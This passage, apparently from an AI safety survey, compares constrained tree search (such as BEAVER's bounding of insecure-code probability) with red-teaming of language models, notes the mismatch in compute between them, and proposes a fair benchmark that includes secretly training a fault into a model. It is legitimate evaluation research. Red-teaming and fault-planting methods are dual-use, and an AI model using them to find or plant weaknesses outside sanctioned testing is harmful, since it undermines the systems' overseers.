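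None of the studies described here compares constrained search with red-teaming on the same model using equal compute. The papers on constrained search compare it mainly with random sampling or other constrained searches, and the red-teaming papers compare attackers with each other. The two methods have also been run with very different amounts of compute. If replies average 300 tokens, red-teaming with 102,400 queries takes about 31 million forward passes of the target model. BEAVER, the tree-search program, used about 340,000 to bound the probability of insecure code for 300 prompts. The red-teaming total includes searching through thousands of kinds of query, so the two totals don't show which method is more efficient.

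A fair experiment could give both methods the same open model, failure test and amount of computation, including any used to train an attacker. It could draw prompts from real users and score each method by how much of the failure probability it found. A count of failures would not work as a score, because an attacker can produce endless variations of one prompt. This experiment would favour constrained search, because the failure test would be known from the start. To test discovery, researchers could train an unusual fault into the model without telling either team, and measure how much computation and human reading each needed to find it.
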